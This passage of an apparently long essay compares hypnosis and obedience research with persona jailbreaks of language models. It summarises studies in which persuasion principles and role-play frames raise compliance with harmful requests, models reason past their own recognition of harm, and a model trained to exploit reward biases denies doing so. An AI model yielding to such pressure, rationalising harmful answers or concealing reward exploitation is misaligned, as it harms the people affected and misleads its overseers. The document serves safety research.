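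Unequal pressure on the subjects weakened both experiments. Rowland had pressured his hypnotised subjects hard but not the 42 others, and Young had not pressured his subjects in the same way once they were awake. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) therefore repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better controls.

Orne and Evans selected six students who responded very deeply to hypnosis and six who had not responded in at least two long attempts to hypnotise them. As in Orne's other experiments, the unresponsive students were simulators. Evans told them to pretend to be hypnotised, and Orne, the hypnotist, did not know who was pretending. This is called the real-simulator design. As in a blind drug trial, a hypnotist who can't tell the groups apart can't press one group harder or hint to it that a refusal would be fine. If simulators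 do whatever hypnotised people do, the situation is enough to explain the behaviour, although the two groups may have different reasons for it. If only the hypnotised people comply, hypnosis may have added something.

Each session began with the student taking a coin, a piece of chalk, a lizard and a harmless snake out of a box. Orne then told the student to pick up a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, but a sheet of glass had slid silently across the opening. Next, the student watched nitric acid eat into a coin for about a minute. Orne told the student to snatch the coin out of the acid, which was real, with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water. While Orne washed the student's hand, someone swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne then told the student to throw the liquid in Evans's face.

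Two more groups of students were awake and not pretending to be hypnotized. With one group, Orne acted as though they would naturally comply. With the other, he stressed the danger and showed that he expected them to refuse, which is how he thought Rowland had treated his 42 subjects.

| Group (six people in each) | What Orne conveyed | Attempted all three dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | He expected compliance | 5 |
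| Simulating | He expected compliance | 6 |
| Awake | He expected compliance | 3 |
| Awake | He expected refusal | 1 |

The one hypnotised student who didn't comply became so upset at the harmless lizard that the session stopped there. In the waking group that Orne expected to comply, five of the six did both acid tasks, but two of those five refused to touch the snake.

The next day, Orne asked the five hypnotised students who had complied whether they would do the same things awake. They had no memory of the session, and this time his manner suggested they might well say no. After some persuasion, two still reached for the snake and threw the acid, and a third took out the coin, but none did everything. Young had seen a similar change and credited it to hypnosis, but Orne's manner had changed along with the hypnosis, so either could explain the difference.

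With six people in each group, the experiment can't exclude a modest effect of hypnosis. Five of the six hypnotised students attempted everything, compared with three of the six waking ones. The simulators also had a special motive, to please one experimenter by deceiving the other. Still, the result removes the evidence that Rowland and Young thought they had.

### Why the students felt safe

Afterwards, nearly all the students who had complied said they had felt quite safe. Many had been frightened or disgusted, but they were sure that responsible scientists would not let anyone be harmed. They supposed that somebody had removed the snake's venom or fangs. Some doubted that the acid was real even as they put a hand in it. Others assumed that Evans would duck, and one decided that he was only an image produced by mirrors.

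The students therefore did not see the act as equally harmful in both settings, so the override argument fails on that premise as well as on pressure. The two failures are connected, because pressing harder makes the act seem less harmful. Orne's earlier paper describes a hypothetical experimenter who tells a volunteer that a pill is poisonous and then tells the volunteer to swallow it. The more clearly the experimenter means it, the more certain the volunteer becomes that the pill can't be poisonous, because no responsible researcher would poison anyone.

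People outside the experiment had no such assurance. When Orne and Evans informally showed the apparatus to colleagues in their department, every one of them refused even to take the coin out of the acid and could not be persuaded to do it.

Orne and Evans stress that the experiment doesn't show whether hypnosis can make people do things they truly believe to be harmful, because simulators performed the tasks just as readily. They doubted that any laboratory experiment could settle the question, since they had yet to find an act that was safe enough to request and that subjects would refuse when the experimenter clearly expected them to comply.

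### Looking for an act that people would refuse

Later experimenters tried acts that were offensive instead of dangerous. Cutting up a flag is a real act even in an experiment, whereas a hidden sheet of glass can make a snake harmless. Heap (2025), in *Hypnosis and Will*, lists experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which subjects mutilated a Bible, cut up the national flag, made slanderous statements or agreed to deal in heroin. He doesn't think the experiments were very good, but he reports that people pretending to be hypnotised were as likely to obey as hypnotised people.

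In the experiment with the flag and the Bible, a quarter of all the subjects declined one task or the other, so psychologists had finally found tasks that some people would refuse. Another experiment tested moral objections directly by sorting 24 responsive students by whether they thought it wrong to call someone a particular obscene name. The experimenters later suggested, to some students under hypnosis and to others awake, that they use the name on an intruder. One of the twelve who objected did so, compared with six of the twelve who didn't object. The students' objections evidently still affected what they did, but the sample was too small to show whether hypnosis weakened those objections slightly.

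One troubling case took place outside the laboratory. M. V. Kline induced an attorney, who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law, to expose himself in what looked like a public place. The police had quietly kept the public out. Some hypnotists could get the attorney to do this and others could not. But nobody tested whether he would have agreed without hypnosis, so the case can't show that hypnosis overrode a refusal.

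Orne thought that hypnosis could have a milder effect, much like that of one or two drinks. After a drink, people feel permitted to do what they were already tempted to do, and he thought this often mattered more than the alcohol's physical effect. At a boys' camp, he once watched a hypnotist suggest to a kitchen worker that he interrupt the director's Sunday service and announce that the director's moustache had to go. The worker did so with great confidence, and Orne thought he must have found it very gratifying.

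These experiments may not involve hypnotic suggestion. Heap points out that telling people to lift an arm is an instruction, not a suggestion. Throwing acid on request is much closer to following an instruction, even if the hypnotist also talks about an irresistible urge. A persona jailbreak is also closer to an instruction, since the user wants the model to supply something, so research on obedience may explain persona jailbreaks better than research on hypnotic suggestion does.

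### Three readings of a persona jailbreak

Researchers can easily establish both the refusal and the compliance in a language model because they can give the same request to fresh copies of the model hundreds of times, which no hypnotist can do with a person.

Equal pressure is much harder to establish. The role-play frames in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* ended with instructions about what to write, which the plain requests lacked. Those instructions contributed more to harmful compliance than the persona did. Comparing a plain request with a full role-play frame therefore repeats Rowland's mistake with his 42 visitors, because the pressure differs between the two conditions.

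That study also found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones inside the frame. This doesn't show that a model classifies a framed request as just as harmful, because it could represent a topic as dangerous and still treat the request as acceptable in that setting. Similarly, Orne's students had watched the acid eat into a coin, yet nearly all of those who reached into it felt sure they would not be harmed.

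There are at least three ways to understand what happens when a frame succeeds, and the password game can illustrate all of them.

The frame may lead the model to reinterpret the request as harmless, because a password that is only part of a story wouldn't open a real gate. If so, the model should refuse again when told that its answer will have real effects, but not when given an irrelevant remark of the same length.

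Alternatively, the tendency to refuse may remain while something else outweighs it, such as the tendency to follow instructions or to continue a text in the style in which it began. This is the closest thing to an override. If so, more serious requests should need stronger frames, and unrelated kinds of pressure should add up. Strengthening refusal inside the model should also help even with the character still in place, as it did when Bosco and Srinivasan amplified refusal in Falcon-Mamba. However, strong enough amplification can make a model refuse almost anything, including harmless requests, so producing a refusal this way doesn't prove that a suppressed one was already there.

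It is also possible that the refusal belongs only to the Assistant, not to the character being played. The castle's treacherous steward, for example, has no reluctance to overcome when he reveals the password. If this is right, the choice of character should matter a great deal. Lu and colleagues found that a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel, which supports this reading. The main evidence against it is that frames often worked without an assigned character, though those frames may have implied one.

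An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying one thing for each. The steward would be loyal or treacherous, the password would open a real account or nothing, and the player would ask once or keep insisting, which makes eight versions of the game with the same request in each. If the model is reinterpreting the request, it should give up the password mainly when the password opens nothing. If pressure outweighs a refusal, insistence should matter most. If the character has no refusal, the steward's loyalty should matter most. More than one of these factors could matter, and results might differ between models.

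### Pressure with the role held constant

Orne's students took off their jackets without being hypnotised. The equivalent control for a persona jailbreak would put social pressure on a model without changing its role, to measure the effect of pressure alone. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, comes close to this.

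The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. All three models reasoned before answering. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model graded the answers as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

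| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (a respected expert is involved) | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (an easier request comes first) | 47% | 83% |
| Liking (praise and friendliness) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour to return) | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof (other people do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |

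Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the odds of compliance more than doubled, but the pooled rates give an odds ratio of about 1.9.

This is good evidence that pressure can change refusals without a newly assigned persona. In four of the seven published examples, though, both versions of the prompt assign the model the same role. That role can't explain the difference by itself, but the pressure may act through it. For instance, an appeal to shared identity may give the character a reason to help, which fits the reading that the character has no refusal of its own.

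Commitment produced the largest increase, at 36 points, and its published example assigns no role. But the model had already answered an easier question in the same conversation, so its own helpful answer was part of the text it was continuing. Orne and Evans similarly worried that the chalk and lizard tasks might have led their students on by small steps. They ran a group without these warm-up tasks, but the result was unclear because the two experimenters understood the group's purpose differently and treated its members inconsistently.

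Some forms of persuasion also make a request look more legitimate. A request may seem less likely to cause harm if a respected expert is involved or if other people routinely do the same thing, just as the pill seemed safer when the experimenter insisted. Praise (liking) and favours (reciprocity) offer no such reassurance, so the increases they produced are the clearest evidence of pressure alone. At 7 points each, they are the smallest in the table. This comparison is only suggestive, because Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles when the results depended heavily on each prompt's wording.

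The choice of substances is a more serious limit. The researchers ran a pilot and kept substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes changes easier to detect, but it means that they mostly tested requests the models did not refuse consistently. Orne had noted that when people are already ambivalent, a very small shift can produce a large change in behaviour, so we can infer little from an average increase of 16 points about requests that models refuse firmly. At least one result suggests that pressure can weaken firmer refusals too. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% in a single pair of prompts.

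These models are also well behind the current frontier, and newer models may resist better. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-4o mini's compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%, but that model did not reason before answering, and the request, to insult the user, was milder. In the newer study, the reasoning models' outputs sometimes identified the persuasion, and one described the user as trying to butter the model up, but persuasion still worked overall.

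### Whether a story has real consequences

Orne retells Pierre Janet's 1889 account of a hypnotised woman who stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar in front of an audience of magistrates. After the magistrates left, the remaining students suggested that she was alone and should undress, and she woke up at once. At some level, she could evidently tell that the murders were pretend but that the undressing would be real.

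When a language model reveals a secret inside a story, the act is real, like the undressing. A character can stab another character without hurting anyone, but a working password or real instructions for making a drug work as well in a story as in a plain answer. Orne's students were right to think that someone had made the snake safe, but putting dangerous information in a story doesn't make it safe, and a model that treats it as harmless for that reason is wrong. If persona jailbreaks work by making requests seem harmless, models are making a mistake that Janet's subject did not make.

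Researchers could test whether models keep track of consequences by comparing requests whose harm stays inside the story with requests whose harm would leave it. A model that distinguishes them should describe the steward betraying the king but refuse to reveal the real password. A model can play a role without causing harm, at least when researchers intervene, since Qwen kept playing the information broker harmlessly under Lu and colleagues' activation cap.

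It would be harder to find out whether a model believes a setting is real. Asking it draws attention to the question and may change the answer. Telling it that the consequences are real may not work either, because the model could take the statement as part of the story. Orne saw this problem in hypnosis experiments, which he compared to a play within a play. The hypnotist's words belong to the inner play, but subjects interpret them in light of the outer one, where they are volunteers in university research. For a model, the statement would have to come from outside the story, for example in the system message. Researchers would also have to check that it changed the model's predictions about what would happen next as well as its wording.

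The problem also affects published jailbreak rates, since nearly all of them come from tests. A model that recognised a test might answer more freely because nobody would get hurt, or refuse more often because safety tests reward refusal. The published rate would then be too high or too low for ordinary users, and readers couldn't tell which from the rate alone.

Orne proposed making the situation in hypnosis experiments more believable by using a hypnotist with little prestige who plainly stood to gain something important from the subject's act. The subject could then no longer assume that scientific curiosity was the only motive. The equivalent for a model would be a request from someone who would obviously profit from the harm, with nothing to suggest a test, a lesson or fiction written for its own sake. If the model still answered when given a persona, it would be much harder to argue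 that it had taken the request to be harmless.

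## Registering harm without acting on it: dissociation accounts

Orne's students reached into the acid because they trusted the experimenters to have made it safe. In dissociation theories of hypnosis, by contrast, one part of the mind registers a pain or an intention while the part that speaks has no access to it. A persona jailbreak would fit this description if the model registered a request as harmful but that information never reached whatever produces its refusals. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the safety relay measurements, the contrast between harmful and benign requests faded before the answer began.

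### Hilgard's hidden observer

The psychologist Ernest Hilgard revived the idea of dissociation in the 1970s. According to his neodissociation theory, the mind has many partly independent systems for perceiving and acting, which an executive system normally coordinates and monitors. In this theory, hypnosis divides the executive system, and one part carries out the suggestion behind a barrier resembling amnesia, so the person feels an arm rise but has no sense of raising it.

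Hilgard found apparent evidence for the barrier during a classroom demonstration. He told a hypnotised student that the student was deaf, and the student stopped reacting to loud noises. Someone wondered whether some part of the student could still hear. Hilgard quietly asked him to raise a finger if so, and the finger went up. The student then asked why his finger had moved.

In later experiments, hypnotised people held a hand in ice water after a suggestion that the hand would feel nothing. They said aloud that they felt little pain. The experimenter had also told them that a hidden part of them knew what was happening in their body, and that this part would answer when he touched their shoulder. When he did, some reported much more pain. Hilgard called this second source of reports the hidden observer. Riva and colleagues describe it as a part of consciousness that seems to monitor experience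 without being able to influence it.

The instructions are a problem because they more or less describe the result. A person told that a hidden part of them knows more than they do has learned a role, much as the students in Orne's lecture learned the false claim that the dominant hand goes stiff under hypnosis.

In 1980 Spanos and Hewitt tested this by changing how they described the hidden part. They told some highly responsive people that it would be more aware of the pain, and told others that it would be less aware. In the first group, the hidden part reported more pain than the person did aloud, and in the second it reported less. If the hidden part had simply been reporting pain that a barrier kept from the person's awareness, its reports should not have reversed.

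This means that the reports can't establish that the hidden observer exists. The instruction about a hidden part is itself a suggestion, given to people chosen because they respond to suggestions, so it could create a fictitious observer. But it might just as easily distort the reports of a real one, so the ice water could still have left a hidden trace.

### Intending without being aware of it

Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner's cold control theory explains hypnotic responses without a second observer. It builds on the view that a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a higher-order thought (HOT), which is a thought about being in that state. A hypnotic response is "cold" because the person controls it without an accurate HOT about doing so.

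*Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* gives the example of a suggestion to hear a mosquito. The person intends to imagine the buzzing and does so, but without the usual awareness of intending it, so the buzzing seems to come from a real mosquito. The intention and the ability to carry it out are intact, and only the person's monitoring of the intention has changed. Control itself doesn't get weaker in this version of the theory, although Knafo and Weinberger's description of the theory as a "cooling" of conscious control can give that impression.

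Kirsch's later response set theory, as Lush and Dienes summarise it, instead explains the same experience by claiming that all behaviour is unintentional and the feeling of agency is always an illusion formed after the fact. On this view, being unaware of how one produced a hypnotic response is no odder than being unaware of how one solved a mathematical puzzle.

If Hilgard was right, a good enough method should recover the blocked information regardless of what the subject has heard about hidden parts. Role-taking and expectancy theories predict that the recovered report will follow the subject's idea of the part or the subject's expectations, as Spanos and Hewitt found. Cold control implies that hypnosis gives people no new abilities, since they respond using only abilities they could use deliberately. It also implies that people who are poor at noticing their own intentions should respond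 more readily. Sarbin's emphasis on talent for playing parts and Kirsch's emphasis on expectancies don't suggest this link.

Hilgard's theory has a fairly clear equivalent for language models. Information about harm would persist while the model plays a persona, and something other than the character's own words could recover it. Cold control theory is much harder to apply. The model would have to choose to comply while misrepresenting its own choice, and there is no accepted way to measure what a model represents about its own intentions. Cold control also involves a lack of awareness of intending, not of harm.

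### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked whether a model's refusal direction also represents the harmfulness of a request, as earlier researchers had assumed. They had noticed that deleting the formatting marker between the request and the answer often stopped models from refusing harmful requests. This suggested that the refusal might form at the marker, after the model had processed the request.

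They therefore recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the marker. At each position, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones formed two clusters. The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests lay closer to the refused harmful cluster. At the end of the marker, they lay closer to the accepted harmless cluster. The activations reflected whether the request was harmful at the first position, and whether the model was about to accept or refuse it at the second.

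The direction separating harmful from harmless requests at the first position was almost unrelated to the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.1. However, steering along either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone were not evidence that the two directions had different functions.

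To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a request about baking a cake, models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The test works only with harmless requests, because for a harmful one, removing the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction both produce "No".

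A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may mostly make the model produce words associated with refusing. Their interpretation of the refusal direction is therefore less secure than their interpretation of the harmfulness direction.

Jailbreak prompts generally produced a weak refusal signal, but for some of them the harmfulness signal remained strong. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal was 75% accurate on persuasion prompts given to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen for unsafe content. The model evidently contained some information about harm even when it would otherwise have answered.

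### Harm signals while the answer is under way

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied persona frames specifically and kept measuring after the model had started to answer. They derived the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

In Llama, successful persona jailbreaks activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction, as a dissociation theory would predict. Among other jailbreaks, rewording a request removed the harmfulness signal but left a refusal signal, and disguising the request as computer code removed both. Dissociation may therefore describe persona jailbreaks, but it doesn't describe jailbreaks in general.

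The pattern was also less clear in Qwen, where persona prompts produced moderate to high signals along both directions and lay fairly close to ordinary harmful requests. Because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, the harmfulness direction may partly reflect differences in style.

Once the models began to answer, the harmfulness signal was strong for both the persona and the reworded prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model "knows what it is producing" but fails to turn this knowledge into a refusal. The refusal signal was also strong, even though the model was complying. They think it arrives too late to change the answer, but the refusal direction may measure something other than a tendency to refuse at that stage. They also took the reading for each kind of prompt at the token where it peaked, which makes brief signals look more prominent.

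Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the two signals would occur together on harmful prompts, which in Hilgard's terms is like removing the barrier. The average success rate across four types of jailbreak fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Ordinary training on the same data without the coupling lowered the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, respectively, but made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On one test of such refusals, the rates were 23.9% and 33.9%, compared with 3.5% and 2.6% with coupling.

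This supports the idea that a weak connection between the two signals contributes to harmful answers. One of the four jailbreaks used a fictional frame, and coupling the signals cut its success rate to 1% in both models. But the four did not include the persona prompts whose signals were most clearly separated in Llama, so the experiment did not test coupling on the strongest case for dissociation.

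### Information that is present, and information that a model knows

When a surgeon cuts the leg of a patient under general anaesthetic, nerves in the leg still carry signals that an instrument could detect, but the patient doesn't know about the cut. A harmfulness signal in a model's activations could be similar. By itself, it shows only that a researcher can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by looking inside the model.

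The signal during an answer is particularly easy to overinterpret. Chua and colleagues found the direction by comparing activations during harmful answers with those during benign ones. It should therefore be active when the model writes something harmful, just as a direction found by comparing French with English should be active when the model writes French. A model probably couldn't write dangerous instructions without some internal trace of the subject.

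Evidence that a model knows something is stronger when changing the signal also changes what the model does with the information. When Zhao and colleagues asked a model about harm, shifting the harmfulness direction reversed its answer. Their published examples are plain requests, though. To make the same case for persona jailbreaks, researchers would need to show that a model in character can still use the information, for example to answer a question about harm correctly or to choose a safer course when one is available. In the password game, if the steward gave up the password but, when asked, correctly picked out which of his statements would let an intruder in, that would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than a pattern in the activations.

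### Reasoning that identifies the harm and continues

Reasoning models offer another kind of evidence because they write out intermediate steps before answering. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues) describes a failure in which a model recognises that a request has a harmful purpose, then overrides that judgement later in its reasoning. *SafeRBench* (2025) tested 19 reasoning models and found that reasoning improved recognition of harmful intent, but that larger models tended to help anyway and could produce more usable harmful content.

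What happens between recognising harm and answering is relevant to dissociation accounts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models with rewards for misbehaviour and used another model to label the reasoning before each harmful answer. In models previously trained with the intention of giving them a particular character, the reasoning before about 86% of seriously harmful answers described the request as harmful or included a question about whether to answer it. The figure was 24% for gpt-oss-20b, which had no such training. In about 72% of the cases where the character-trained models' reasoning raised the problem, it also interpreted the rule too narrowly to cover the request.

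This looks more like rationalization than dissociation. Hilgard's barrier should keep the pain out of the subject's spoken report, whereas these models stated the concern and then gave reasons to proceed anyway, all in the same text. This is closer to the reinterpretation described in the last section, except that the request starts out forbidden and the model's own reasoning makes it seem permitted.

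Agents that carry out tasks can also fail to apply knowledge about risk that they can state in general terms. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) reports that agents passed more than 98% of the tests when asked directly whether actions were dangerous. They did considerably worse at spotting the same sort of risk in a record of actions, and passed fewer than 26% of the tests in which they had to avoid it themselves.

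*SEAM* (2026) shows that computer-using agents' judgements of harm depend on when they are asked. It gave agents harmful tasks, each paired with a matching harmless one. When asked for a judgement, agents that reasoned first said the task should stop in 90 to 97% of the harmful cases and 9 to 15% of the harmless ones, yet they still confirmed harmful actions. But the agents did not always have that judgement available when they acted. They answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact that made the action harmful was on the record in front of them, but in only 2 to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier.

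A correct answer to a direct question therefore doesn't show that the agent was using the same information a moment before. The question may have prompted it to combine facts it had left separate. Ordinary forgetfulness works like this in people, and we can explain it without assuming a divided mind.

These experiments show that models can recognise harm and go ahead without a persona. None of them used a persona to obtain the harmful answer, so they can't show that a persona separates recognition from action. Testing that would require comparing how often the reasoning identifies the harm, and how often the answer complies anyway, with and without a persona. Even then, written reasoning may not reflect what drives an answer, a problem *SEAM* also notes.

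### A second persona that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) deliberately built the closest thing to a hidden observer in a language model. In *Split Personality Training*, they added a small set of extra parameters to a model and trained them to produce an "honest persona". These parameters stay off while the model answers. Afterwards, the researchers switch them on and insert a sentence that begins a review, and the honest persona comments on the answer and marks it as a pass or a fail. It can't affect the original answer, which is roughly how Hilgard's observer was supposed to work.

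The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. Because the biases were fictional, a reader would have no obvious reason to suspect the answers. The table compares reviewers on answers that did and did not exploit the biases.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
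|---|---|---|
| The concealing model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona, active throughout the text | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona, active only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The honest persona often described the particular bias, although its own training included no examples of it. This is good evidence that the network contained information that its normal answers did not reveal.

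This result is weaker evidence that anything was observing while the model answered. Dietz and colleagues also switched on the honest persona in an empty conversation, and it listed several of the biases there too, so some of what it reports must be knowledge stored in the network rather than a memory of producing a particular answer. In the most accurate version, the extra parameters were active while the model reprocessed the whole conversation, which slightly changed the internal states they were meant to inspect. The version that left those states untouched is a better match for the hidden observer, but it was less accurate overall.

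Dietz and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, including one based on role-play, on Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the honest persona, which is trained separately to review the main model's answers, never passed a harmful one. This suggests that a frame that changes what the main model does doesn't necessarily control the reviewer. But they don't report how many of the 30 attempts produced a harmful answer, so the reviewer may have flagged fewer than 30. The reviewer also didn't need hidden knowledge to catch a harmful answer, because it could read the answer, so an outside model might have done just as well.

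Spanos's objection has some force here, because the honest persona learned from reviews written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and so had been taught how a confession should sound. Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona relied on these surface cues. They trained Gemma to review its own answers, then swapped the instructions that had led to them, which lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points. When they used Qwen's answers instead, which Gemma could have no inside knowledge of, the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. By this rough estimate, about half the effect came from surface cues and the other 4.7 points from Gemma's access to its own reasoning.

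The wording of the review instruction changed accuracy by up to 9 points in some versions and by less than 1 in another. This effect is far smaller than the one Spanos and Hewitt obtained, but all the wordings asked for an honest review. An equivalent of their experiment would tell one reviewer to expect that the model had noticed more problems than it admitted, and another to expect that it had noticed fewer. Dietz and colleagues also propose removing the answer before the review begins, so that the honest persona would have to report what the model had been about to do without being able to read what it did.

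### Whether models lack a supervisor

In Norman and Shallice's model of the mind, routine actions compete automatically for control, and a supervisory system intervenes when a situation is new or difficult. The review by Riva and colleagues is the fullest published comparison of hypnosis and language models. Their argument depends largely on the claim that language models lack the supervisory system that hypnosis impairs.

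They weaken this claim later in the review, where they accept that models have some ability to monitor themselves but describe it as poorly calibrated. They also argue that when a model reasons step by step, the user has imposed that structure. This was a reasonable description of models that reasoned this way only when prompted, but current reasoning models are trained to do it by default.

Riva and colleagues could still reply that such reasoning only resembles monitoring. The test is whether the reasoning affects what the model does, and sometimes it does. In *SEAM*, harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points when the relevant fact was on the current record. In *ShallowDefend*, overwriting a model's written decision changed the safety of its reply. These results rule out the claim that models have no supervision, but they are consistent with the claim that their supervision is unreliable.

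Their account of hypnosis has a similar problem. They cite cold control theory in support, but in that theory executive control is intact and only awareness of it is missing, which contradicts the idea of an impaired supervisor. They also report that hypnosis strengthens the automatic habit of reading a word when the task is to name the colour of its ink. Yet *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* cites evidence that suggestion can reduce this kind of conflict between reading and colour naming, which should be difficult for a mind running on automatic processes alone.

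Riva and colleagues' remaining parallel is that immediate context overrides stable knowledge in both hypnotized people and language models. This is true of models but exaggerated for people, since even a full induction makes them only modestly more responsive. Riva and colleagues also expect small models to be more suggestible than large ones with extensive safety training. Chua and colleagues found the opposite for at least one attack, in which requests disguised as code succeeded 35.0% of the time against the smaller Llama and 68.8% against the 70-billion-parameter version.

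The most useful observation in the review, though it gets little attention, is that some highly responsive people show increased activity during hypnosis in a brain region that detects conflict, but still fail to correct what they are doing. Riva and colleagues suggest that detecting errors has become disconnected from correcting them. *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* (2024) describes a similar theory, dissociated control, in which the systems that monitor and those that act stop communicating properly. Dissociated control matches the Llama results better than either a hidden observer or a missing supervisor, because the harm signal is present and strengthening its connection to refusal makes the model safer. It also doesn't require assuming anything about whether the model, or any part of it, is aware of the harm.

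## How suggestibility is measured in people

Psychologists largely agree on how to measure people's responsiveness to hypnosis, though they disagree about why people respond. They read out a fixed script, usually an induction followed by ten or twelve suggestions, and count the suggestions that take effect. The total is the person's suggestibility, also called hypnotisability. Gélébart and colleagues used a scale like this to choose their volunteers.

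People's scores are quite stable over time, but they predict other behaviour only modestly, and psychologists still dispute what they measure.

### From the Stanford scale to one without hypnosis

The best-known scale is the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C, which Weitzenhoffer and Hilgard published in 1962. A hypnotist tests one person at a time, in about 45 minutes. Some of the twelve items are motor suggestions, which describe a movement as already happening, such as an outstretched hand sinking under a weight. Challenge suggestions tell people that they can't do something, such as bend a stiff arm, and then invite them to try. Cognitive suggestions concern perception or memory, such as hearing a mosquito or forgetting the session. The hypnotist gives one point for each response that meets a set behavioural criterion. A total of 4 or less counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and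 8 or more as high, according to *Neurophenomenology of near-death experience memory in hypnotic recall*.

The items run roughly from easy to hard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hypnotic susceptibility and affective states in bipolar I and II disorders*, gave the scale to 120 healthy students as a comparison group. Of these, 81% passed the first item, hand lowering, and 54% passed a later one, in which the arm feels too heavy to lift. Only 15% hallucinated a voice. The order isn't perfect, because 87% passed the seventh item, a suggestion that they are children again.

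In 1962, Shor and Orne published the Harvard Group Scale, which has twelve items and lets researchers test many people at once. Most of its items are easy motor suggestions, so it is less useful for identifying the most responsive people.

In *The Sussex-Waterloo Scale of Hypnotizability (SWASH)* (2018), Lush, Moga and colleagues adapted a group version of Form C. They cut the induction roughly in half, removed its references to sleep, and dropped two items that can distress people. The resulting scale has ten items and takes about 40 minutes to give to up to 50 people in a lecture theatre.

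Three years later, Lush, Scott and colleagues (2021) removed hypnosis altogether in *The phenomenological control scale*. The scale has no induction, and its script presents the suggestions as a test of how well people can create experiences. The researchers use "phenomenological control" to mean the ability to produce experiences that fit one's expectations.

### One suggestion and two scores

One suggestion on the Sussex-Waterloo scale is that a force is pulling the participant's hands together. Participants hold their arms out with the palms facing, and pass if their hands are less than six inches apart after ten seconds. They also rate the force they felt, from 0 for none to 5 for a pull as strong as if their hands were real magnets. They record both results in a booklet after the session, so even the behavioural score depends on what they remember and are willing to report.

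A person's behavioural and subjective scores can differ. Someone who moves their hands together to be helpful passes the item but should rate the force as 0. Someone else might feel a strong pull but fail because their hands stop seven inches apart. Among 418 students, the two totals had a correlation of 0.70, so they shared about half their variation. The average student passed 3.7 of the ten items and gave an average rating of 1.7 out of 5.

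Behaviour is especially misleading for one of the last items, which suggests that participants will later draw a tree and forget that anyone told them to. On the older scale, anyone who draws the tree passes, including people who remember the instruction perfectly well and simply follow it. Lush and colleagues therefore ask for two ratings, one for the urge to draw (u) and one for how much the person had forgotten (a), and combine them as

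score = √(u × a)

A person scores above 0 only if both parts of the suggestion work. Someone with an urge of 4 who has forgotten nothing scores √(4 × 0), or 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.

Researchers increasingly prefer the subjective score. *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* (Imaizumi and Suzuki, 2025) left out behavioural scoring because it had proved unreliable in the original scale.

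### How scores vary, and how long they last

Most people are moderately suggestible. Barnier, Terhune and colleagues report in *A Componential Approach to Individual Differences in Hypnotizability* that 10 to 15% of people pass few or no items, 70 to 80% pass some, and 10 to 15% pass most or all. Scores on the Phenomenological Control Scale also roughly follow a bell curve, averaging about 1.8 out of 5 in both Japan and Germany. Researchers often define "high" as the top 10 to 15% of their own sample, so a person classed as highly suggestible in one study might be classed as moderately suggestible in another.

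The best evidence that suggestibility is stable over time is *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989), in which Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo tested 50 former students for a third time on an earlier Stanford scale, Form A. The correlation between the first and last scores was 0.71, and the median change was one point out of twelve.

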